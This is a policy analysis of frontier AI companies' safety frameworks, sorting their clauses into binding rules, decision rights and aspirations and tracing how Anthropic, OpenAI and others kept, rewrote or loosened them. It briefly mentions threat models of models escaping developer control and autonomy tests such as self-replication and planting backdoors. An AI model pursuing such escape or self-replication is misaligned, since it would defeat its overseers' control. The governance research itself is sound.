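# Binding rules, decision rights and aspirations in the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies

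## What safety frameworks are and how their clauses are sorted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Few companies can afford to build one; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A safety framework is such a company's published policy on the severe risks from these models, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping its developers' control. It usually sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what it will do if it finds them, and who makes the decisions. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Academics tend to call these documents "frontier safety policies". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes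 them as frameworks in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that depend on a model crossing a specific threshold of dangerous capability.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven more companies had followed by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one and follow it. In both cases, what a company has promised depends on the wording of individual clauses. One clause may forbid the company to release a model, which is a rule the company can break. Another may only settle who decides about the release, and a third may express a hope, which seems impossible to break.

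### If-then commitments

Most frameworks are built on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, stated it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." He added a promise to delay release or further development if needed to have the mitigations ready in time. The delay is the most burdensome part for a company, which could otherwise continue developing and releasing models when its safeguards were late.

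In Karnofsky's example, a model could coach someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. That level of ability is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". Once a model reaches it, the developer must have safeguards in place. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should neither deploy nor even store the model, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. A clause that requires this pause is called a pause rule.

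The "if" half is hard to apply because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would have novices build and release the weapon. As of 2024, developers mostly gave models easier tasks, such as questions on chemistry and biology, and inferred from a poor score that the model was still far from the threshold. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached the threshold, so somebody has to judge whether it has. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "preliminary evidence" that its model Astra might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that the model did meet it, using the words "We now believe". Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

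Karnofsky thought the form was appealing because people don't have to agree on when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect them soon get real safeguards soon, and those who think they will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of some tests. He did not think voluntary commitments would stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he treated them as prototypes for regulation. He also suggested including an "escape clause" in early frameworks, which would let a company stop adhering once a developer outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. A competitor clause is a provision that lets a company change its safeguards because of what a rival has done.

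### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025 and lists nine recurring elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
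| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | none |

Every company had provided for revising its document, and a third had set no condition under which they would stop developing a model. But METR's count of the elements in each framework is a poor guide to how firmly a company has committed itself. For example, METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, although xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". METR also defines several of the nine elements as "intentions".

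Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since METR's comparison, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The OpenAI clauses below come from Version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025.

### Three kinds of clause

Companies seldom mark which of their clauses bind them, so a reader needs a test that a second reader could repeat with the same result. Four questions do most of the work:

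1. Which act must the company perform or avoid?
2. Under what condition, and could anyone besides the decision-maker check that the condition holds?
3. Who may waive the duty without amending the document?
4. What would count as a breach?

A binding rule specifies a definite act and a condition someone can check. Nobody has the power to waive it, and a reader can describe in advance what would breach it. It need not have legal force. A decision right settles who may decide a matter, on whose advice, and who may overrule them. The holder breaches it only by skipping a required step or letting someone else decide, not by deciding badly. An aspiration is a goal, intention or expectation, and a reader cannot describe in advance what would breach it.

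"Someone can check" has to mean someone with access to the company's records. If it meant any member of the public, almost no threshold would pass, because the company that built a model holds most of the evidence about what the model can do.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, separates the early promise to pause from "procedural commitments" such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy. Under the four questions, however, both can be binding rules. A binding rule may require very little, and appointing an officer can qualify because it is an act and the staff would notice an empty post.

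### The test applied

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains one of the clearest binding rules in these documents: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is a public assessment of the dangers of the company's models and of the measures against them. The rule is binding because it requires a specific act, publication, by a deadline that no official has power to extend. If more than six months pass without a report, Anthropic has broken the rule.

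Under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" in each report and decide on the plans that follow from it. This clause grants a decision right, so the company would breach it by going ahead without their determination, but they can reach any determination without breaching it. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

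Anthropic puts its aspirations in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". These goals can still be quite exact. In February 2026, the company set a goal of developing, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's restrictions) that would match all the participants in its public bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this goal on October 6, 2026. An outsider could track the date and, to some extent, the measure, but the goal is still an aspiration because missing it would have broken no rule.

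OpenAI's main clause on deployment is worded as a prohibition but is in effect a decision right. The company states that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. If its leadership is satisfied, the release complies, and a critic who thinks the safeguards are poor cannot point to a breach. Amazon's clause is similar. When tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". The trigger is fairly definite and the duty falls on a named team, but that team could call almost any safeguard appropriate.

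Meta comes closer to a rule. It writes that if a model reaches the critical threshold and "cannot be mitigated", then "we will stop development". Stopping is a definite act that employees could observe, but the condition is weak because a company that still hoped to find a mitigation would not yet have to stop. The clause is therefore also a decision right, though a doubtful case.

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, if a model reached the warning level before mitigations were ready, the company would pause the model's release or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The company could therefore have complied by running more tests without ever pausing.

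Mixed clauses like these count as binding rules if a reader with the company's records could identify a breach without relying on the company's own opinion. If that opinion is the only basis for identifying a breach, the clause is a decision right, even if it names no official. When a clause offers alternatives, the least demanding one determines its label. When it combines two duties that could stand alone, each gets its own label. If the label is still in doubt, the clause gets the weaker one and a note saying so.

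Under the coding rule, a clause can count as binding even if it contains a judgment word. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began from "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Taken alone, "acceptable" would make this a decision right. But the policy also tied capability thresholds to sets of technical and operational measures, called AI Safety Levels, so a reader could compare the protections in place with the standard. The pause rule therefore counts as binding, but with some doubt, because Anthropic had already made the requirements of the relevant level "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" in October 2024.

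### What the verbs do

"Must" and "require" impose a duty, but a later word can weaken it. For models that reach the Critical threshold during development, OpenAI writes that "we also require safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The safeguards are mandatory, but "sufficiently" lets OpenAI decide how much they must reduce the risks.

These documents usually express duties with "will", and what the duty is depends on the verb that follows. If a company says "we will publish" and does not, anyone can see the failure. "We will strive" and "we will aim" are aspirations. Anthropic uses both forms in its section on outside review. The company "will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" of its Risk Reports, which is an aspiration. At a minimum, though, it "will complete a full external review process" whenever a report covers highly capable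 models and has significant redactions. This second clause is worded like a binding rule but is a decision right, because its definitions make both conditions matters of judgment. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and redactions are significant if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges them so. The decision right is comparatively strong on redactions because any of those four can make the finding.

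A clause worded "expect to" is a prediction. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own industry-wide recommendations on known chemical and biological weapons, but adds that it "cannot make guarantees". If it stopped meeting them, its prediction would be wrong, but it would not have broken a commitment.

How to classify a clause that uses "may" depends on who is given permission. A clause under which a board may halt a release is a decision right. xAI writes that it may use certain procedures on itself, which it could do anyway, so that clause is an aspiration at most.

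### The clause that governs the others

A binding rule is one that nobody may waive without amending the document, so its strength depends on how hard the document is to amend. In Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the trust. This consultation requirement does not give the trust a veto. Anthropic must publish the new version and log the differences, but it may wait until the day the version takes effect. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so a small group can decide both what a rule means and whether to keep it.

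The amendment clause is a decision right over every other clause, and companies do use it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month interval ran out (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months in the next version, explaining that rushed tests are worse.

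A rule in these documents can be binding even though the company's board can amend it. An amendment leaves a public record with a date and usually a reason, while a quiet waiver may leave no record. Amending a rule also takes more people than waiving it. Both are modest obstacles to changing a rule, and they are why it is worth distinguishing between breaking a rule and rewriting it.

### An older scheme from international law

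Scholars of international agreements had met the same difficulty, since states also sign texts that range from strict duties to aspirations, mostly without a central enforcer. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds the parties, so that their conduct can be judged under the rules and procedures of law. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, authorize or forbid. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The scales vary independently. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is fairly precise, but its signatories explicitly declined to make it legally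 binding.

The scheme explains why a word like "sufficient" matters more in a company framework than in a statute. Lawmakers often write general standards ("do not drive recklessly") instead of exact rules ("do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour"), and this works because courts later decide what counts as reckless. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts are few, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves. A company applying its own framework likewise mostly decides for itself what "sufficient" means.

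Their analysis of escape clauses also applies to safety frameworks. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Because the party judges this for itself, the clause makes the whole treaty less binding. A competitor clause that leaves the company to assess its rivals has the same weakness. The amendment clause corresponds to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, on whom they draw, called "rules about rules", which confer power to create, change or extinguish the rules on conduct.

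Still, the three scales are poorly suited to sorting clauses in company frameworks. Voluntary policies rank near the bottom on obligation almost by definition, and near the bottom on delegation as long as companies interpret their own texts, so only precision would separate one clause from another. And since delegation concerns third parties, the scales don't distinguish a chief executive who decides alone from one who needs the board's consent, a difference that decision rights capture.

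The three-way sort has no degrees, so a dated and measurable roadmap goal shares a label with a vague wish, and a decision by the chief executive shares one with a decision by an independent body. The sort also doesn't measure how much a clause demands, which is a deliberate omission in the legal scheme. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced a duty to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff with a duty to share them with at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Both versions are binding rules, but the new one, although it specifies a number, lets the company share the reports with fewer people. As Abbott and colleagues point out, if drivers normally go 50 miles per hour, an instruction to "drive slowly" may slow them more than a limit of 55.

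The definition leaves out compliance because, if only obeyed rules counted as law, researchers could not ask whether making a rule more law-like leads states to obey it. For the same reason, this report labels clauses in safety frameworks by their published wording, not by what the companies then did.

### Six outcomes

Each clause can end in one of six ways.

- *Kept*: the company did what the clause required, on time. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable, and it published the one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.
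- *Kept late or in part*: the tests that Anthropic finished three days late belong here, as do tests from the same review that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- *Breached*: the company did the forbidden act, or never did the required one, while the clause was in force.
- *Rewritten before it applied*: the company removed or changed the clause before its condition came true. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It had not yet applied the third level to any model.
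- *Never triggered*: the clause is still in force and its condition has not occurred.
- *Impossible to check from outside*: the evidence is private. Only people inside Anthropic can count whether 200 employees received the unredacted report.

Some cases fall between two of these. Anthropic also mentions in its first-year review that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which had to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. The company listed this as falling short of "the full letter" of its requirements. A strict reader could call it a breach in that domain.

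A clause is also hard to sort when a company replaces it while its condition is close to being met. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a formal case about the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Although the duty was not triggered, this report counts it as rewritten before it applied, because the label "never triggered" would hide Anthropic's withdrawal of the clause.

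Aspirations need gentler handling. A company can meet a goal, meet it late or miss it, and a miss is not a breach.

### Evidence of competitive pressure

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether competition led a company to weaken or rewrite a clause. The first is the company's own explanation. Anthropic attributes its 2026 rewrite to "a collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others moved forward. Such a statement is direct evidence of the motive the company wants to present. It may also be the more comfortable explanation, since it is easier to say publicly that rivals would not stop than to admit that the company could not build the safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so its statement is evidence of anticipated pressure rather than of a response to a particular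 rival's move.

Timing is weaker evidence, because the leading developers release models so often that some launch will fall near almost any date. A shortened test or a loosened clause in the same week as a competitor's launch is suggestive, but it is stronger evidence when something else supports it, such as staff accounts of a hurried schedule.

The best evidence would be a company invoking a competitor clause, because it would then be responding to a rival's conduct under a provision written for that purpose. How much outsiders would learn depends on how the framework is written. Anthropic's current policy requires disclosure when a company decision rests partly on comparison with other developers and Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high. Anthropic must then explain in its Risk Report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison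 affected its assessment. Under a framework without this requirement, a company could make the same decision without any public record of it.

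## 2023: the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, on December 18, and labeled it a beta. Both companies acknowledged earlier work by ARC Evals, which later became METR. ARC Evals published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic focused on what must happen when a model reaches a given level, while OpenAI devoted more of its rules to who makes decisions.

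### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's policy covered catastrophes directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required containment measures before the company trained or stored a model, and deployment measures before anyone used it, including the company's own staff.

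ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2, where models show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little risk because they are unreliable or not much better than a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4.

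The autonomy threshold was fairly exact. A model reached it by passing at least half of a set of tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm or planting a backdoor in an open model, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. Anthropic called its five listed tasks placeholders, but anyone with the results could have worked out whether a model had reached the threshold. The misuse threshold had no pass mark, and Anthropic planned to work out with biosecurity experts what would count as a substantial increase in risk.

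In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's added risk against what people could already do with tools such as search engines and textbooks, but not against other companies' language models. Otherwise, each company could use the others' dangerous models to excuse its own. Even if other models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

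### The pause rule and the tests behind it

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. Its step-by-step response to a triggered test required a pause in training, although "and/or", taken alone, would have let the company keep training as long as it delayed the release.

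If the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic had to activate them before it continued training. If they were not, it had to stop and analyze the risk. It could then resume in one of two ways:

- If it found that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, it had to write new tests and update the policy, which needed the board's approval.
- If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.

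If a model had already passed the next level during training, staff had to lock down its weights immediately, and a group including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic had to stop offering it to new customers but did not have to withdraw it from existing ones.

The pause is a binding rule because anyone with the company's records could check whether training had continued after a test triggered it. The conditions for resuming were less clear. ASL-3 security had to make it "unlikely" that non-state attackers could steal the weights, and the appendix mostly lists what "labs should" do. In the discussion thread *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one commenter called these security commitments "merely aspirational". Another replied that they had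 a deadline, since Anthropic had to meet them before it scaled to ASL-3 models. The second commenter is right about the deadline, but it does not make the standard more exact, and Anthropic would have judged whether it had met that standard.

The rule also depended on testing often enough. Anthropic committed to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in training methods, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly missed the trigger in one test could exceed it by almost a factor of four before the next, which would still leave a factor of about 1.5 for training to continue while staff ran the tests. The intervals are binding rules, but the margin is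 an aspiration ("We have aimed to set"), and the policy gives no method for confirming its size.

Anthropic also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same at each later level. It thought it was too early to write rules for systems nobody had built, and described the scheme as "building the airplane while flying it". The promise was meant to ensure that the company always had a limit it had not yet reached. This rule is binding but lenient, because Anthropic could choose where to set the next limit.

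### The emergency exception

The policy's one explicit exception is for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example is a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, when AI would help with the defense. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities and make its case publicly "to the extent possible".

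This is a competitor clause, but a narrow one that would not apply if an ordinary commercial rival pulled ahead. METR had suggested a broader version, under which a developer could continue scaling if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's version is harder to invoke but does not require this disclosure.

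The policy doesn't explicitly state who could invoke the exception. Anthropic placed it under the policy's update process, which suggests that any loosening would have been an amendment needing the board's approval. The clause is a decision right because nobody could identify a breach without relying on the company's view of the emergency.

### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company had to publish changes before they took effect. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the trust every quarter and note any deficiencies. Both bodies would also receive the results of the safety tests promptly.

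In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, which pushes directors to put financial returns first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may also weigh the public interest, but that status alone doesn't make them answerable to the public. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes Anthropic's remedy, a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and would elect a growing share of its board. The board chose the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, who had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with ARC Evals, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

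The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust get their power from a special class of stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic said the trustees would elect a majority within four years. They can also request information from the company, which may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

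However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

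The trust had no veto over the safety policy, so it could influence a decision to pause mainly through the directors it elected. In 2023 it could not yet elect a majority of the board. A commenter in the announcement thread later observed that the trust had appointed only one director when it could have appointed three of the five.

### OpenAI's risk scores and limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracks four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would score each as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, a model scores medium if it gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. It scores high if it gives such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, and critical if it does so for anyone at all.

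Each model got two scores per category. The pre-mitigation score was for the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, and it determined how much security the model needed. The post-mitigation score came from running the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. It would repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, compared with a fourfold increase for Anthropic.

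The deployment limit depends on a score with a written definition, which a reader could compare with the test results. This makes the limit firmer than OpenAI's later "sufficiently minimized" clause. It therefore counts as a binding rule, although words like "meaningfully" leave room for dispute. But in its section on testing, OpenAI describes the same limit more loosely, as a level it is "aiming" for.

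The limit on development is weaker. OpenAI said it would continue to increase a dangerous model's capabilities only "if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that doing so is safe. The test is the company's own confidence, so the clause is probably a decision right rather than a binding rule. OpenAI also said that a pause in deployment or development might be necessary, but only as a "last resort".

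### Who decided at OpenAI

OpenAI published the framework a month after its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, so readers paid close attention to the decision rights. The Preparedness team, a technical group, ran the tests and proposed scores. The Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, reviewed the evidence and recommended what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone he designated, made the final decision. The board received the documentation automatically and could reverse a decision or order a different course.

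OpenAI stated that leadership could make decisions without the advisory group's participation and that the group had no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board.

This process covered changes to the scores and to the framework itself, so the chief executive could approve an amendment, which would stand unless the board reversed it. At Anthropic, an amendment needed the board's approval first. OpenAI's binding rules were easier to rewrite because a change could take effect without any action by the board.

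Press coverage sometimes confused the roles. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) described the board's power correctly, but the headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) attributed to a safety team a veto that the framework does not give it.

### The main clauses sorted

| Company | Clause | Deciding words | Label |
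|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause after a triggered test | "pause training and analyze the level of risk" | Binding rule |
| Anthropic | Finding that a test was too cautious | "determined to be overly conservative" | Decision right |
| Anthropic | Testing intervals | "every 4x jump in effective compute"; "every 3 months" | Binding rule |
| Anthropic | Safety margin in the tests | "We have aimed to set" | Aspiration |
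| Anthropic | Defining the next level | "before we first train ASL-3 models" | Binding rule |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 security | "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" | Decision right (doubtful) |
| Anthropic | Emergency exception | "could envisage a substantial loosening" | Decision right |
| Anthropic | Amendments | "approval by the board of directors" | Decision right |
| Anthropic | Officer's report | "Each quarter, they will share a report" | Binding rule |
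| Anthropic | Preparing for a pause | "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" | Aspiration |
| Anthropic | Publishing test results | "where possible" | Decision right |
| OpenAI | Limit on deployment | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" | Binding rule |
| OpenAI | Limit on development | "if we can reasonably assure ourselves" | Decision right (doubtful) |
| OpenAI | Testing interval | "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase" | Binding rule |
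| OpenAI | Security for high-risk models | "as assessed and implemented by the Security team" | Decision right |
| OpenAI | Leadership's role | "default decision-maker on all decisions" | Decision right |
| OpenAI | Board's role | "may reverse a decision" | Decision right |
| OpenAI | Monthly risk report | "can adjust this cadence as needed" | Decision right |
| OpenAI | Outside audits | "at a cadence specified by the SAG" | Decision right |

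OpenAI's Preparedness team had to produce a report every month. This requirement looks like a rule but fails the test, because the advisory group's chair, leadership or the board could change the interval without amending the document. The audit clause is similar. OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its scores but set no date for the first audit, and in its example scenarios it assumed that qualified auditors "can be found".

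### What the documents were for

METR hoped these policies would push companies to get protections ready in time and give the world practice for later rules based on testing. It expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". METR revised that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that it was presenting the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

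In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive called responsible scaling policies a prototype for regulation. He also wanted staff to expect that missing a safety deadline would affect Anthropic's ability to keep training models and ship products on time, and said that teams such as security were already hiring faster to prepare for ASL-3. In the announcement of its own policy, Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt it and start a "race to the top", but called its commitments "our current best guess". OpenAI presented its framework as a "living document" for deciding when it was safe to proceed, and encouraged other companies to adopt similar approaches.

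### How early readers judged them

Supporters valued the policies mainly because they made a pause more likely. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argued that Anthropic's policy reduced risk by creating urgency around protective measures and by raising the chance of a pause if those measures came too slowly. He did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation. Evan Hubinger went further in *RSPs are pauses done right*, arguing that the policies offered a concrete proposal to make scaling depend on test results, while the pause movement lacked a coherent policy position. Neither was disinterested, since Christiano was an Anthropic trustee and Hubinger a researcher there.

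Some people who followed the field closely also welcomed OpenAI's beta framework. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework*, thought it was too early to celebrate an unfinished document but expected to be happy with the final version. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, liked that the company had set separate thresholds for deployment and for further training.

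The most detailed early criticism was *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, by Simeon Campos, who works on AI standards and posted as simeon_c (2023). He pointed out that other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they are below that level. US nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 years. Anthropic had given no comparable figure, so a reader could not tell how much danger would remain after the company met every ASL-3 requirement. Campos suggested asking experts to estimate the yearly chance that particular states would steal an ASL-3 model. He also objected to a "white knight clause that kills commitments", which lets a company drop its restrictions to save the world from someone worse.

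His point about numbers is strong, but the objection to escape clauses applies more to METR's suggested wording than to Anthropic's narrower text. Other critics thought the companies were asking too little of themselves. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* concluded that "none are close to adequate", though some were considerably better than others.

### Was the pause rule presented as unconditional?

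Anthropic described its ASL-3 commitments as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect". Amodei told the summit that if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until certain safeguards were in place. He mentioned no exception for emergencies or for the behavior of rivals, and Anthropic mentioned none a year later when it summarized the original policy in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

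The policy was more qualified. It included the emergency exception, and Anthropic wrote that its testing protocol, like the rest of the document, "can and likely will be amended over time". Anthropic also mentioned in the launch announcement that the board could approve changes. But readers would naturally have expected those changes to be refinements, because Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level or adjusting the tests.

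The later commenter in the announcement thread who had criticized the trust also called Anthropic's presentation "misleading in practice", arguing that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that the company was unlikely to stop until its safeguards were sufficient. The first claim goes too far, since the response procedure did require training to stop if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready. But the board could change that procedure at any point, so the policy did not guarantee that a pause would last. Anthropic had made the rule independent of what ordinary competitors did, and it publicly stressed the duty to pause much more than its power to change that duty. It used that power to replace the pause rule in 2026.

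### What the first year could test

Several of Anthropic's clauses applied from the first day. It had to test its models on schedule, have an officer in post and send quarterly reports to the board and the trust. Only insiders could check most of this, and the public knows about the late round of tests only because Anthropic reported it. Outsiders could check whether the company published a model card for each significant new model and announced policy changes before making them. They could also see, as a commenter in the announcement thread noted, that it had no public bug bounty, although its list of security measures included one. The lack of a bounty was hardly a breach, because Anthropic had written only that such programs "should incentivize exposing flaws".

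The pause rule, the ASL-3 safeguards and the promise to define ASL-4 could not be tested in the first year, because all three depended on a model reaching the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic did not activate its ASL-3 safeguards until May 2025. It also did not invoke the emergency exception.

At OpenAI, the limit on deployment applied to every new model. When the company published a model's score, outsiders could compare the release with it, but they had to trust the tests behind the score. The limit on development applied only once a model reached critical risk. The creation of the advisory group was easier to verify, and OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) reports that the company set it up. OpenAI also formed a Safety and Security Committee of the board in May 2024 to oversee major releases. It was harder to verify whether the board would ever overrule the chief executive.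 The board had no duty to reverse any decision, so a year without a reversal could mean that the directors agreed with every decision or that they had not looked closely.

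## 2024 to 2026: the Seoul pledge and the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

Until May 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published its own on May 17, and a few days later sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish one. The pledge appears in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later.

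### What the companies promised in Seoul

The pledge is voluntary. Its clearest binding rule is the deadline for each signatory to publish a framework on severe risks, which was the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each signatory also had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples. These are binding rules too, because a reader can check whether the framework contains the thresholds and examples. The thresholds could be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or the safeguards in place, so Cohere and NVIDIA, which have no capability thresholds, have not necessarily broken the pledge.

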